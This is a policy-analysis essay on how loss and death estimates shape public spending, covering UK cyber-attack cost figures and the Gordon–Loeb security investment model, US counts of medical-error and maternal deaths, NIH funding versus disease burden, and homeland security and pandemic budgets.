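*Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), from Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, reports an estimate by the consultancy KPMG that significant attacks cost UK businesses £14.7 billion a year. KPMG estimated the average cost of such an attack at almost £195,000, which implies about 75,000 attacks a year. It counted only successful attacks that cost at least £500, and its data came mainly from the United States. Another consultancy, Alma Economics, estimated the cost of intellectual property theft at between £1 billion and £8.5 billion. Even the top of that range is below Detica's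 £9.2 billion, despite 14 years of inflation and a much larger online economy.

DSIT calls the figures indicative and warns against adding them together. When it published them in November 2025, the government had already planned a new cyber strategy and, in July 2024, had announced a bill on the security of essential services. Two months after publication, a member of Parliament asked what cyber attacks had cost the economy in 2025. Narayan (2026), the minister who replied, gave £14.7 billion as an estimate but did not mention the American data. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* also repeats the figure while arguing that political and business leaders have failed to keep pace with the threat.

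### How a loss figure could set a company's budget

Governments can treat a cost estimate as background to a decision about national security. A company could use a loss figure more directly, to decide how much to spend on its own protection. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two American accounting researchers, published the standard model for that decision in 2002.

Let v be the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security, L the loss if a breach happens, and z the extra spending. The function S(z,v) gives the probability of a breach after the spending. One simple version is

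S(z,v) = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how well the spending works. The probability falls as z grows, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending:

total cost = vL / (αz + 1) + z

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives (αz + 1)² = vαL, so the best spending is

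z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

If a company has a 40 per cent chance of a breach that would lose it $10 million, and α = 0.000001, the first $1 million spent on security would halve the risk. Here vαL is 4, its square root is 2, and the optimal spending, z*, is $1 million. This reduces the chance of a breach to 20 per cent and the expected loss from $4 million to $2 million, for a total expected cost of $3 million including the security spending.

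Now suppose that the true loss is still $10 million but the company works from a wrong figure.

| Loss the company believes | Spending it chooses | True chance of a breach | True expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | $0 | 40% | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| $5 million | $0.4 million | 28% | $2.8 million | $3.2 million |
| $10 million (correct) | $1.0 million | 20% | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
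| $20 million | $1.8 million | 14% | $1.4 million | $3.2 million |
| $40 million | $3.0 million | 10% | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |

The formula recommends spending on protection only when the expected loss, v × L, exceeds 1/α, which here is $1 million. If recorded losses are a quarter of actual losses, the estimate no longer exceeds that threshold and the formula recommends spending nothing. An undercount can therefore make protection against a serious risk seem not worthwhile.

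In this example, an exaggerated estimate does as much damage. A company that believes a figure four times too high spends $3 million and ends up no better off than one that spends nothing. It will have fewer breaches, which may benefit its customers, but the security spending cancels out the savings.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the two broad families of function they studied, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. For the simple function above, the maximum is 25 per cent, which is the $1 million in the example. Later researchers constructed other functions for which a higher share is justified, so the limit is a rule of thumb for plausible cases.

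### How security managers set budgets

The model needs a probability, a loss and a measure of how well spending works, and few companies have all three. In the mid-2010s, Tyler Moore, Scott Dynes and Frederick Chang interviewed 40 security executives and managers at companies and government agencies about how they decided what to spend. Most did not calculate a return on investment. They relied mainly on frameworks, which are published lists of good practice, and used them to look for gaps in their own defences.

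Managers can use a security framework without knowing how much cybercrime costs the country. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, certifies organisations that have five basic controls in place, and DSIT reports that these organisations make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. This comparison overstates the scheme's effect, because careful companies are more likely to apply, but managers can still act on it.

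Companies do not always spend more on security even when they can see a loss in their own accounts and need not rely on a vendor's estimate. In IBM's 2025 survey of organisations that had suffered a data breach, 49 per cent planned to increase their security spending afterwards, down from 63 per cent the year before. Some of the others may already have been spending enough.

National loss figures therefore probably have little direct effect on most company budgets. They may still affect budgets indirectly if they lead legislators to impose rules or framework writers to add a control. The table of mistaken beliefs describes a company that follows the formula, but the interviews suggest such companies are rare.

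### Ransomware

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to release them. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $32,320,105. That was about 0.15 per cent of all losses in its annual report on internet crime, and ransomware ranked eighteenth of 26 crime types by losses. Gold courier scams, in which fraudsters send someone to collect cash or precious metals from the victim's home, led to about 725 complaints and $311.8 million in losses, almost ten times the losses from ransomware.

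The FBI warns that its ransomware figure is "artificially low". It normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and payments to outside specialists who repair the damage. Some organisations report an attack without stating a loss, and the total excludes attacks reported directly to FBI field offices. The average of about $9,000 per complaint is far below KPMG's figure of £195,000 for a significant attack.

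According to SC Media's *Cyber-enabled fraud, ransomware losses spike, FBI reports* (2026), the FBI's total for reported ransomware losses in 2024 was just over $12 million, from 3,156 complaints. That year the health insurer UnitedHealth alone paid $22 million to the attackers of its subsidiary Change Healthcare. The rise in the FBI's total to $32 million in 2025 is just as hard to interpret, because complaints rose by only 14 per cent and a few organisations deciding to enter a loss on the form could account for most of the increase.

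A company that put the FBI's $9,000 into the Gordon–Loeb formula would spend nothing, and a government that allocated money by reported losses would put ransomware far behind courier scams. The US government gave it much higher priority. In April 2021 the Justice Department set up a ransomware task force. In May an attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the east coast, and within weeks the department told prosecutors to give ransomware a priority similar to terrorism. That October the White House brought together more than 30 countries to coordinate against it. Reported ransomware losses were $29.1 million in 2020, the most recent annual figure when the task force began, and almost the same in 2025.

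Officials were responding to harm that the figure leaves out. Ransomware left drivers queuing for fuel in 2021, and in 2024 an attack on a supplier to several English hospitals disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. SC Media notes that ransomware hit 14 of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors. Investigators also know far more than the published total shows, because victims and field offices give them details of individual attacks. They had evidence of severe harm even without a good estimate of its annual cost.

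The pipeline attack plainly made the effort a higher priority but could not have started it, because the task force already existed. Work on a better count came afterwards. In March 2022 Congress ordered the government to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

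## Counted and uncounted deaths in public health

Rich countries issue a certificate for nearly every death, so deaths should be easier to count than losses from cyber attacks. But a doctor or coroner still has to judge the cause, and this attribution filter can make a count too high as well as too low. In the United States, new funding and a new law followed doubtful counts of deaths from medical error and childbirth, while better figures on stillbirths had much less effect.

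### Ninety-eight thousand deaths

In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the US government on health, reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The White House and Congress soon treated this figure as an official statistic, although it was not one.

The committee that wrote the report extrapolated from two studies of patients' records, as Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson (2000) explain in *To Err is Human*. One covered more than 30,000 hospital stays in New York in 1984, and the other covered 15,000 in Colorado and Utah in 1992. Reviewers looked for adverse events, meaning injuries that came from the treatment and not from the illness, and researchers later judged how many of these were preventable. The national estimate is roughly

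deaths from error = admissions × share with an adverse event × share of those events that were fatal × share that were preventable

| | New York | Colorado and Utah |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions, 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events that led to death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Adverse events that were preventable | 58% | 53% |
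| Deaths from error (the four figures multiplied) | about 98,000 | about 34,000 |

The New York figures reproduce the committee's upper estimate, but those from Colorado and Utah give 34,000 deaths, not its lower estimate of 44,000. The committee may have assumed that fatal injuries were preventable more often than minor ones, but it did not show the calculation. The report's most quotable claim was that medical errors killed more people than road accidents (43,458 deaths) or breast cancer (42,297), which an estimate of 44,000 only just supports and 34,000 would have contradicted.

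### Thirteen months to an appropriation

The data and the alarming total were already public. The New York researchers had published their results in 1991, and an extrapolation from them had put deaths from medical error at more than 120,000 a year, but the public had reacted little. The Institute's committee took more care over publicity. Journalists had advised it to keep the message simple and to offer a victim and a villain, so it led with patient safety and blamed badly designed systems instead of bad doctors. Television networks ran the story on 29 November, before the planned release. Within days Congress had scheduled hearings and President Clinton had set up a task force.

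Funding for patient safety rose quickly after the estimate came out. *To Err is Human* (1999) called for a national centre for patient safety with $30 million to $35 million a year at first, rising to at least $100 million. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funds research on how well medical care works, cited the report when it requested $20 million for patient safety in its *Rationale for the Fiscal Year 2001 HCQO Request*. Congress gave it $50 million in a bill that Clinton signed on 22 December 2000, less than 13 months after the estimate. According to AHRQ, its total budget rose by 35 per cent to about $270 million.

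Doctors' organisations had already held a conference on medical error in 1996 and set up a patient safety foundation, but the federal government had spent little on the subject. The estimate is therefore much more likely to have caused the later federal spending than Detica's £27 billion figure is to have caused Britain's cybersecurity programme, which ministers had announced before that figure came out.

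Leape and Berwick (2005), in *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, point out that $50 million was a tiny fraction of the $28 billion budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The $50 million still drew hundreds of new researchers into the field. In 2004, however, the government reserved almost all of the money for studies of information technology.

The report may have had more influence on hospitals than on the federal budget. In 2003 the main body that accredits American hospitals began to require 11 safety practices, such as checking the site of an operation. Individual hospitals reported large gains, including falls of more than 90 per cent in some infections, but few had a comparison group, and several results reached Leape and Berwick only in letters from the hospitals' own staff. National statistics showed little improvement. A single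 estimate had been enough to win the funding, but it could not be used to tell whether the funding worked, and the country had no comprehensive system for monitoring patient safety.

### Disagreement among the reviewers

Critics soon re-examined the studies behind the estimate. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) confirmed that adverse events occur in 2.9 to 3.7 per cent of admissions, but found the evidence on how many were preventable less clear. It described the method used to estimate 98,000 deaths as highly subjective and the method used to estimate 44,000 as unknown.

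The next challenge came from a study of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for military veterans. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, reviewers judged about 6 per cent of the deaths probably or definitely preventable, similar to earlier findings, but they often disagreed about which ones. When the researchers allowed for this disagreement and counted only patients who would otherwise have lived at least three more months, the share fell to 0.5 per cent. They estimated the national total at 5,000 to 15,000.

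Disagreement among reviewers inflates the count of preventable deaths because such deaths are rare. If 30 of every 1,000 hospital deaths are preventable, and reviewers misjudge 2 per cent of both preventable and unpreventable deaths, they will miss fewer than one of the 30 but wrongly add about 19 of the other 970. Their total of 49 is 63 per cent too high. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) calculate that a majority vote of three reviewers can inflate the estimate by 50 to 100 per cent. Florêncio and Herley found a similar problem in cybercrime surveys, where false victims can outnumber real ones.

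*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020) pooled eight studies covering 12,503 deaths and found that 3.1 per cent were preventable, which implies about 22,165 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Only about 7,150 of those patients had been expected to live more than three months.

Some researchers think the Institute's estimate was too low. Kohn and colleagues note that the original studies could find only errors recorded in the patient's notes, and counted only injuries above a certain severity. Leape and Berwick cite an estimate that infections caught in hospital kill more than 90,000 people a year, and that most of these deaths are avoidable. Defenders of the higher figures also argue that the total should include the roughly 15,000 people whom the three-month rule leaves out, because a mistake that kills a very ill patient is still a fatal mistake.

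### Would a smaller number have justified the money?

Under any of these estimates, Congress's $50 million would have been worth spending if the research prevented even a small number of deaths. If a life saved is valued at $5 million, for illustration, the programme has to prevent ten deaths a year to cover its cost.

| Preventable deaths a year | Source of the estimate | Share the programme must prevent |
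|---|---|---|
| 98,000 | Institute of Medicine, upper | 0.01% |
| 44,000 | Institute of Medicine, lower | 0.02% |
| 22,165 | 2020 pooled estimate | 0.05% |
| 7,150 | 2020 pooled estimate, life expectancy over three months | 0.14% |
| 5,000 | Veterans' hospitals study, lower | 0.20% |

The highest estimate is about 20 times the lowest, but none of them would have changed the decision. An investment based on a faulty number can still be worthwhile if its cost is small compared with the harm and money can reduce that harm. The hospitals' uncontrolled results cannot show whether the research prevented ten deaths a year.

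Other uses of the same figure are riskier. Insurers and governments use hospital death rates to judge quality and set payments, partly because many people believe a large share of those deaths is preventable. If the true share is about 3 per cent, a hospital's death rate mostly reflects how ill the patients were, and basing payments on it penalises hospitals that take the sickest patients.

### A checkbox on the death certificate

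A death counts as maternal if a woman dies during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause related to the pregnancy. A death certificate that gives only "stroke" as the cause does not show that she was pregnant, so many of these deaths were not counted as maternal in older records. Between 2003 and 2017, US states added a checkbox to their certificates to record whether a woman was pregnant when she died or had been recently.

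States that adopted the box identified more maternal deaths, and their recorded rate rose from 9 to 22 deaths per 100,000 live births, according to *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording*, a review of the international evidence. The review also found more false positives, meaning deaths wrongly marked as maternal.

Because the states adopted the new form one at a time, the change could look like a worsening trend. Suppose childbirth becomes no more dangerous, and the recorded rate is 9 in states without the box and 22 in states with it. The national rate would still rise from 9 to 15.5 once states with half the births had switched, and to 22 once all of them had.

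False positives arise in the same way as in the hospital studies. Suppose 100,000 women of childbearing age die in a year, 500 of them from maternal causes. If the people who fill in certificates tick the box by mistake for one in 200 of the others, they add almost 500 deaths and roughly double the count. *Causes contributing to the excess maternal mortality risk for women* cites studies that found over-reporting of 21 per cent in four states and 50 per cent in Texas, with the most errors among women over 40. That could mislead a health department about which women are in most danger. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the recorded maternal deaths also had causes so vague that they were almost no help in preventing others.

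Researchers disagree about how much of the national rise came from the form:

- *Population-level factors associated with maternal mortality in the United States, 1997–2012* attributes 31 per cent of the rise over those years to the new certificate and another 31 per cent to obesity.
- *Pregnancy-Related Deaths in the US, 2018-2022* cites data from the National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency that compiles death certificates, which suggest that the upward trend may reflect changes in how officials coded deaths. Its rates are more than 50 per cent higher than those of a separate government surveillance system.
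- *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019* argues that the box cannot explain everything, because rates kept rising after half the states had adopted it in 2007, and rose again in 2019, when every state had it.

The rise after 2007 is weak evidence because the other half of the states were still switching until 2017, and the rise in 2019 covers only one year. The argument about race is stronger, because Black and Native American women die at higher rates than white women and the introduction of the box cannot explain the gap.

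### The 2018 law

In December 2018 Congress passed the Preventing Maternal Deaths Act, which supports state committees that examine individual deaths and recommend ways to prevent more. Some states had already run such committees for years.

The United States had no current official maternal death rate when the law passed. The National Center for Health Statistics had stopped publishing a national figure while states used different forms, and it resumed only with the data for 2018, after a gap of 11 years. Legislators had to rely on other estimates, such as one from the Global Burden of Disease, an international study, which put the rate at 26.4 deaths per 100,000 births in 2015. That was high for a rich country, but such estimates also depend on death certificates.

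The agency tried to reduce the errors when it resumed publication. It now ignores the pregnancy box for women over 44, and when the box is the only sign of pregnancy, it treats only the underlying cause of death as maternal, not the other listed conditions. *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* still found that the box alone identifies most recorded maternal deaths, and recommended training the people who fill in the certificates.

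The committees were worth funding even if the rate was badly wrong. Their members read the records of each case, so they can tell when a woman was never pregnant. They judge more than 80 per cent of pregnancy-related deaths preventable. Hindsight may bias this judgement by reviewers too, but random mistakes lower a share this high, because there are more preventable deaths to misjudge than unpreventable ones.

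### Stillbirths

The first comparable global estimates of stillbirths came out in 2006, when the World Health Organization (WHO) and a separate group of researchers published very similar figures for the year 2000. *Monitoring maternal and newborn health outcomes globally* notes that both acknowledged that many countries lacked reliable data. The United Nations counts stillbirths from 28 weeks of pregnancy, while some other estimates start at 20 weeks.

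By then governments had agreed the Millennium Development Goals, targets for reducing poverty and disease by 2015. The goals covered deaths of mothers and of children under five. Stillbirths fall in neither group, because child mortality statistics count only children born alive. *Stillbirths in urban Guinea-Bissau* reports that national and international birth statistics often leave out stillbirths too.

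The missing estimate probably contributed to the omission, since without one nobody could have set a baseline for a target. It cannot be the whole reason, because maternal health got its own goal even though many poor countries had no reliable count of maternal deaths either.

The Sustainable Development Goals, which replaced them in 2015, are a better test. Global estimates of stillbirths had existed for nine years, and the medical journal *The Lancet* had devoted a series to the subject in 2011. There were then about 2.6 million stillbirths a year. The new goals included a target for deaths of newborn babies but none for stillbirths.

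The figures did help produce a smaller commitment. In 2014 WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, launched the Every Newborn Action Plan, which asks each country to reduce stillbirths to 12 or fewer per 1,000 births by 2030. *Global Stillbirth Policy Review* found that countries which actively report to the plan have set stillbirth targets, though these may be the countries that already cared about stillbirth. Most countries still do not prioritise it. *Global perspective on stillbirth burden and data gaps* (Hug and You, 2024) put the global rate at 14 per 1,000 births in 2021, or 1.9 million stillbirths.

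Funding for stillbirth prevention is harder to trace than targets, because the main ways to prevent stillbirths are better care in pregnancy and during labour, which donors and health ministries usually pay for under maternal or newborn health. A donor could have spent more because of the *Lancet* series of 2011 or 2016 without the increase appearing under stillbirths in its budget. The targets that countries adopted suggest that attention grew, but they do not show whether funding rose.

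### What else a problem needs

Newborn deaths far outnumber maternal deaths, yet governments and donors gave priority to mothers much earlier, so the size of the death toll does not explain which of these problems got attention. *Monitoring maternal and newborn health outcomes globally* cites Smith and Shiffman's explanation that advocates had presented maternal survival as a matter of social justice since the 1980s, while newborn survival was split between the maternal and child health movements and neither made it a full part of its work. Stillbirths probably had even less political support.

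Shiffman and Smith (2007), in *Generation of Political Priority for Global Health Initiatives*, proposed a framework of eleven conditions in four groups. One condition is a credible indicator, a measure that shows how severe a problem is and can track progress. The table applies the four groups to medical error and stillbirths.

| Group | Conditions | Medical error, 1999 | Stillbirths, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
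| Actors | Unity among experts, leaders, guiding institutions, public campaigns | Prominent committee, federal agency ready to take the money | Advocates divided between maternal and child health |
| Ideas | A shared view among experts, a message that persuades outsiders | Blame the system, not the doctor | Stigma made the subject hard to discuss |
| Political context | A good moment, bodies able to coordinate action | Immediate interest from Congress and the president | New global goals, but no target |
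| The issue | Credible indicators, severity, effective remedies | Doubtful estimate, many deaths, some proven remedies | Better estimates, more deaths, known remedies |

Stillbirths had the stronger case on the last row and the weaker one on the other three. Shiffman and Smith drew their framework from a case study of the campaign to reduce maternal deaths, which began in 1987 and which they still considered to be at an early stage 20 years later. They don't claim that a problem needs all eleven conditions, or say how much each one matters. The framework is therefore easier to fit to a case whose outcome is known than to use for predicting which problem will be funded next.

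### Spending and the burden of disease

Individual cases can mislead, but the NIH publishes what it spends on each disease, so researchers can compare spending with harm across many diseases. They can measure harm in deaths or in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to early death or disability.

*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compared 2006 funding for 29 conditions with their burden in 2004. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) examined 13 years between 1994 and 2019. The table shows the share of the variation in funding that each measure explains, on a scale from 0 to 1. Carter and Gevorkian's figures are averages that leave out HIV/AIDS.

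| Measure of burden | Gillum and colleagues | Carter and Gevorkian |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Years of life lost | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Deaths | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| People living with the disease | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New cases | about 0 | 0.02 |

The correlation between DALYs and funding is about 0.6 in the first study and 0.4 in the second. The results differ partly because of method. Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which compare proportional differences between diseases, and found that a doubling of DALYs went with about 37 per cent more funding. Carter and Gevorkian used each disease's raw share of the total, so a few very large budgets can hide a pattern among the rest. When they included HIV/AIDS, the average share of the variation in funding explained by DALYs fell to 0.004.

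Not all studies agree. *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* cites two others that found a positive association between funding and burden. But even the most favourable figure above leaves two thirds of the variation unexplained, for diseases whose toll is among the best measured in the world.

In 1998 Congress tried to strengthen the link between disease burden and NIH funding by asking the Institute of Medicine to review how the NIH set priorities. The Institute recommended giving more weight to disease burden. DALYs explained 39 per cent of funding in 1996, before the review, and 33 per cent ten years later.

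Habit is one reason research funding doesn't follow disease burden. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* compared 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019 and, as Carter and Gevorkian report, found that most received similar funding in both years, whatever had happened to their burden. Large changes, such as the increase for Alzheimer's disease from 2016, were political decisions made without any change in the disease's share of the burden.

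Matching funding exactly to disease burden would not necessarily be the best use of the money. Some diseases offer better scientific prospects than others, and research on one disease can help treat another, as HIV research did for hepatitis C. Past spending can also reduce a disease's burden, which makes a successful programme look overfunded. These reasons could justify some of the mismatch, but they hardly explain why chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that killed 132,000 North Americans in 2004, received only $67 million.

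### Dollars per death

Public campaigns may explain some of the difference. Gillum and colleagues found that the income of charities devoted to a disease predicted its NIH funding even after they allowed for DALYs. Together the two explained 41 per cent of the variation in funding. Charities may win funding for a disease, or they may raise more because the public already cares about it.

The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012). She found that diseases with strong advocacy organisations gained funding, and that their campaigns also changed how Congress thought about medical research as a whole. The Society Pages, a sociology website, summarises her argument that policymakers came to see patients, instead of researchers, as the people the money was for. Once each disease stood for a group of patients competing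 for money, it seemed natural to ask whether each group was getting its fair share. Answering that required a common measure, and research dollars per death became one.

The choice of yardstick matters a great deal, as a calculation from the funding and burden figures that Gillum and colleagues published shows.

| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 | Dollars per death | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
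| Depression | $335 million | about $335,000 | $73 |
| AIDS | $2,902 million | $207,000 | $4,980 |
| Breast cancer | $718 million | $13,500 | $1,050 |
| Lung cancer | $266 million | $1,470 | $192 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | $398 million | $750 | $131 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67 million | $510 | $41 |

AIDS, which had powerful campaigners, ranks high on both measures. Breast cancer received about nine times as much funding per death as lung cancer. This fits Best's finding that ideas about which patients deserve help increasingly influenced funding, but doesn't prove it.

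Few death certificates list depression, partly because the statistics class suicides as injuries, but North Americans lost more healthy years to it than to any other condition in the study. A senator who compared diseases by dollars per death would conclude that depression already had more than its share of funding. Gillum and colleagues, using DALYs, ranked it the most underfunded of the 29 conditions.

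## Terrorism, pandemics and reactor accidents: spending without a steady count

The diseases that the NIH funds research on kill people every year, so anyone can compare their tolls. Terrorism, pandemics and reactor accidents kill few people or nobody in a normal year, and a normal year's count gives almost no indication of how bad the worst year could be. The United States still spent heavily on terrorism after 2001, spent on pandemics in bursts, and made the owners of nuclear plants pay for safety all along. All three risks would have received very little if governments invested only in risks with large official figures.

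### Three thousand deaths and a new department

Terrorism had an official count before the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the FBI had published annual reports on it since the mid-1980s. The yearly figures in Wikipedia's *Terrorism in the United States* add up to 307 deaths from 1979 to 2000, including 178 in 1995, the year of the Oklahoma City bombing. The other 21 years averaged about six deaths each, and there were none in 2000.

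The table lists those deaths beside federal funding figures from the Congressional Budget Office's *The Proposed Homeland Security Budget for 2013* (2012). The funding figures are for fiscal years, which end on 30 September, so Congress had set the 2001 budget before the attacks.

| Year | Deaths from terrorism in the US | Federal funding against terrorism (2012 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 4 | $8 billion |
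| 2001 | 3,008 | $12.1 billion |
| 2002 | 4 | $27.8 billion |
| 2003 | 0 | $51.0 billion |
| 2006 | 1 | $62.8 billion |
| 2009 | 18 | $76.0 billion |
| 2012 | 7 | $68.0 billion |

Part of the jump in 2003 reflects a change in definition, because the government began counting all border and aviation security as homeland security that year. Other estimates start from a higher base and show slower growth. The National Priorities Project (2013), a research group that tracks federal spending, gives $16.0 billion for 2001 and $42.4 billion for 2003, without adjusting for inflation. Funding in 2003 was probably between two and a half and three times its 2001 level, rather than four times.

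Funding had already risen by about half in the three years before the attacks. Legislators were worried enough about the growth to demand an annual report on it, according to *Combating Terrorism* (2002) by GAO, Congress's auditors. A national commission had also examined homeland security at length as a mission of government in February 2001. This fits Kingdon's account of a focusing event that opens a window for existing proposals. But if funding had kept growing at its earlier rate of about 15 per cent a year, it would have reached about $37 billion by 2009, roughly half of what Congress provided.

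The number of deaths does not explain why the spending continued. From 2003 to 2008 Congress provided about $355 billion, while terrorists killed three people in the United States. The FBI's *Terrorism 2002-2005* lists 24 incidents over four years. Domestic extremists carried out 23 of them, nearly all attacks on property by animal rights and environmental activists. An official who set priorities from that list would have focused on protecting property such as fur farms and car dealerships.

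The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress formed from 22 agencies in November 2002, sustained this spending, and what had started as emergency money became routine. Supplementary funds, which Congress adds outside the normal budget, made up $6.4 billion of the $51.0 billion total in 2003. By 2011 there were none, yet the total had risen to $66.9 billion. The department has since grown well beyond terrorism. USAFacts puts its spending in the 2025 fiscal year at $115.3 billion, which also covers immigration enforcement and disaster relief.

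The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 3,577 people killed by terrorists on American soil between 1975 and 2025 in *Politically Motivated Killers*. Most of them, 2,979, died in the attacks of 11 September 2001, and another 168 died in the Oklahoma City bombing. All other attacks over those 51 years killed 430 people, an average of between eight and nine a year.

### How many attacks would justify the money?

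The political scientist John Mueller, who is also a fellow at the Cato Institute, and the engineer Mark Stewart tried to work out whether the increase was worth its cost. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, use a short formula:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

They put the extra spending since 2001 at $75 billion a year, which includes intelligence and state and local spending. They assume that older security measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by half, and that the new money cut it by another 45 percentage points. This is generous, since it leaves terrorists with only a 5 per cent remainder. An attack like the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010 might have cost $100 million. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the number of attacks needed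 to break even:

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day. For attacks as costly as the 2005 London bombings, at $5 billion each, the figure is about 33 a year, and for attacks on the scale of 2001, at $200 billion each, it is nearly one a year.

The same method may justify some counterterrorism spending. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, apply it to the FBI's counterterrorism work, which cost about $3 billion a year. If the FBI reduced the risk by 90 per cent, it would need to stop one attack like those of 2001 every 60 years to justify that cost. Mueller and Stewart accept that some readers will find that plausible.

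Critics of this approach object mainly to its reliance on past attacks. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, responds to the popular remark that more Americans drown in their baths than are killed by terrorists, and quotes the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff: "People who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong". Bath deaths are many small, unrelated events, so next year's total will resemble this year's. Terrorism is "fat-tailed", meaning a few rare events cause most of the harm, and even 50 years of records may not include the worst.

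Mueller and Stewart's figures depend heavily on rare, extreme events, such as a hypothetical nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal in New York with losses of $5 trillion.

| Assumed chance of the explosion without the new spending | Benefit of the new spending | Worth $75 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | $2.25 billion | No |
| 1 in 100 a year | $22.5 billion | No |
| 1 in 30 a year | $75 billion | Breaks even |
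| 1 in 20 a year | $112.5 billion | Yes |

Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, point out that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year, and that none had happened by 2018. This is good evidence against 20 per cent but poor evidence against 1 in 30 a year, because at that rate there would still be about a 69 per cent chance of eleven years without an explosion. The record of attacks therefore cannot settle, for someone who fears a nuclear bomb, whether the spending was worthwhile.

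Mueller and Stewart have a better answer, which does not depend on the probability. Anyone who thinks nuclear terrorism is that likely should spend the money on preventing it, but most of the $75 billion went on other things. The formula also assumes that the new spending cuts the risk of a nuclear attack by 45 percentage points, and airport screening surely does not do that.

Others argue that deaths are low because the spending works. Mueller and Stewart examined 124 Islamist plots in the United States up to 2017, 97 of which the authorities broke up. They judge that without those arrests, deaths might have risen from six a year to 12 or 18, but the spending would have to save 11,797 lives a year to be justified. Their count cannot include people whom security measures deterred from plotting, though they argue that a determined attacker would have chosen an easier target.

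Jennie Easterly and Joshua Geltzer, who worked on counterterrorism in the Obama White House, argue in an article that GantNews reprinted that the statistics are irrelevant. Terrorism frightens voters, who can then change elections and push countries into wars, so preventing attacks also prevents that reaction. The cost of the reaction was certainly large after 2001. But although fear explains why Congress acted, it does not explain how much Congress chose to spend. By Mueller and Stewart's account, many Americans still told pollsters, after more than $1 trillion of extra spending, that they felt no safer from terrorism than before the attacks, and Britain, which probably faced a greater threat from within, spent proportionately less than half as much.

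The Department of Homeland Security did not calculate the amount either. To decide which sites to protect, it often added a score of up to 80 points for a site's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A site with 70 points for consequences and no chance of being attacked would therefore outrank one with 40 points for consequences that was certain to be attacked, by 70 to 60. Multiplying the scores would have given the first site zero. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found none of the department's methods for analysing terrorism risk adequate for making decisions.

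### Pandemic money before 2020

Some of the money for pandemics was budgeted as defence against terrorism. In late 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and biological weapons became part of homeland security. The president's request for 2013 included $4.1 billion for the health department's homeland security work, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The money covered research on drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and the Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and equipment. Laboratories and stockpiles can also help in a natural outbreak, but nobody had sized these budgets for that purpose.

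Grants to state and local health departments for emergency preparedness also rose and then fell, from about $940 million a year soon after the anthrax letters to $675 million by 2020. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

Congress approved larger sums during outbreaks. In November 2005, as avian flu spread in Asia, President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress provided about $6 billion over the following months. It approved more than $7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. Most of each sum went to the immediate emergency, and little became a permanent part of the budget.

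Officials issued many warnings in the quiet years between pandemics. Britain's National Risk Register, a ranking of emergencies that the government first published in 2008, placed pandemic flu at the top for impact. In January 2019 the US intelligence agencies told Congress that the country remained vulnerable to the next pandemic. That September the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy.

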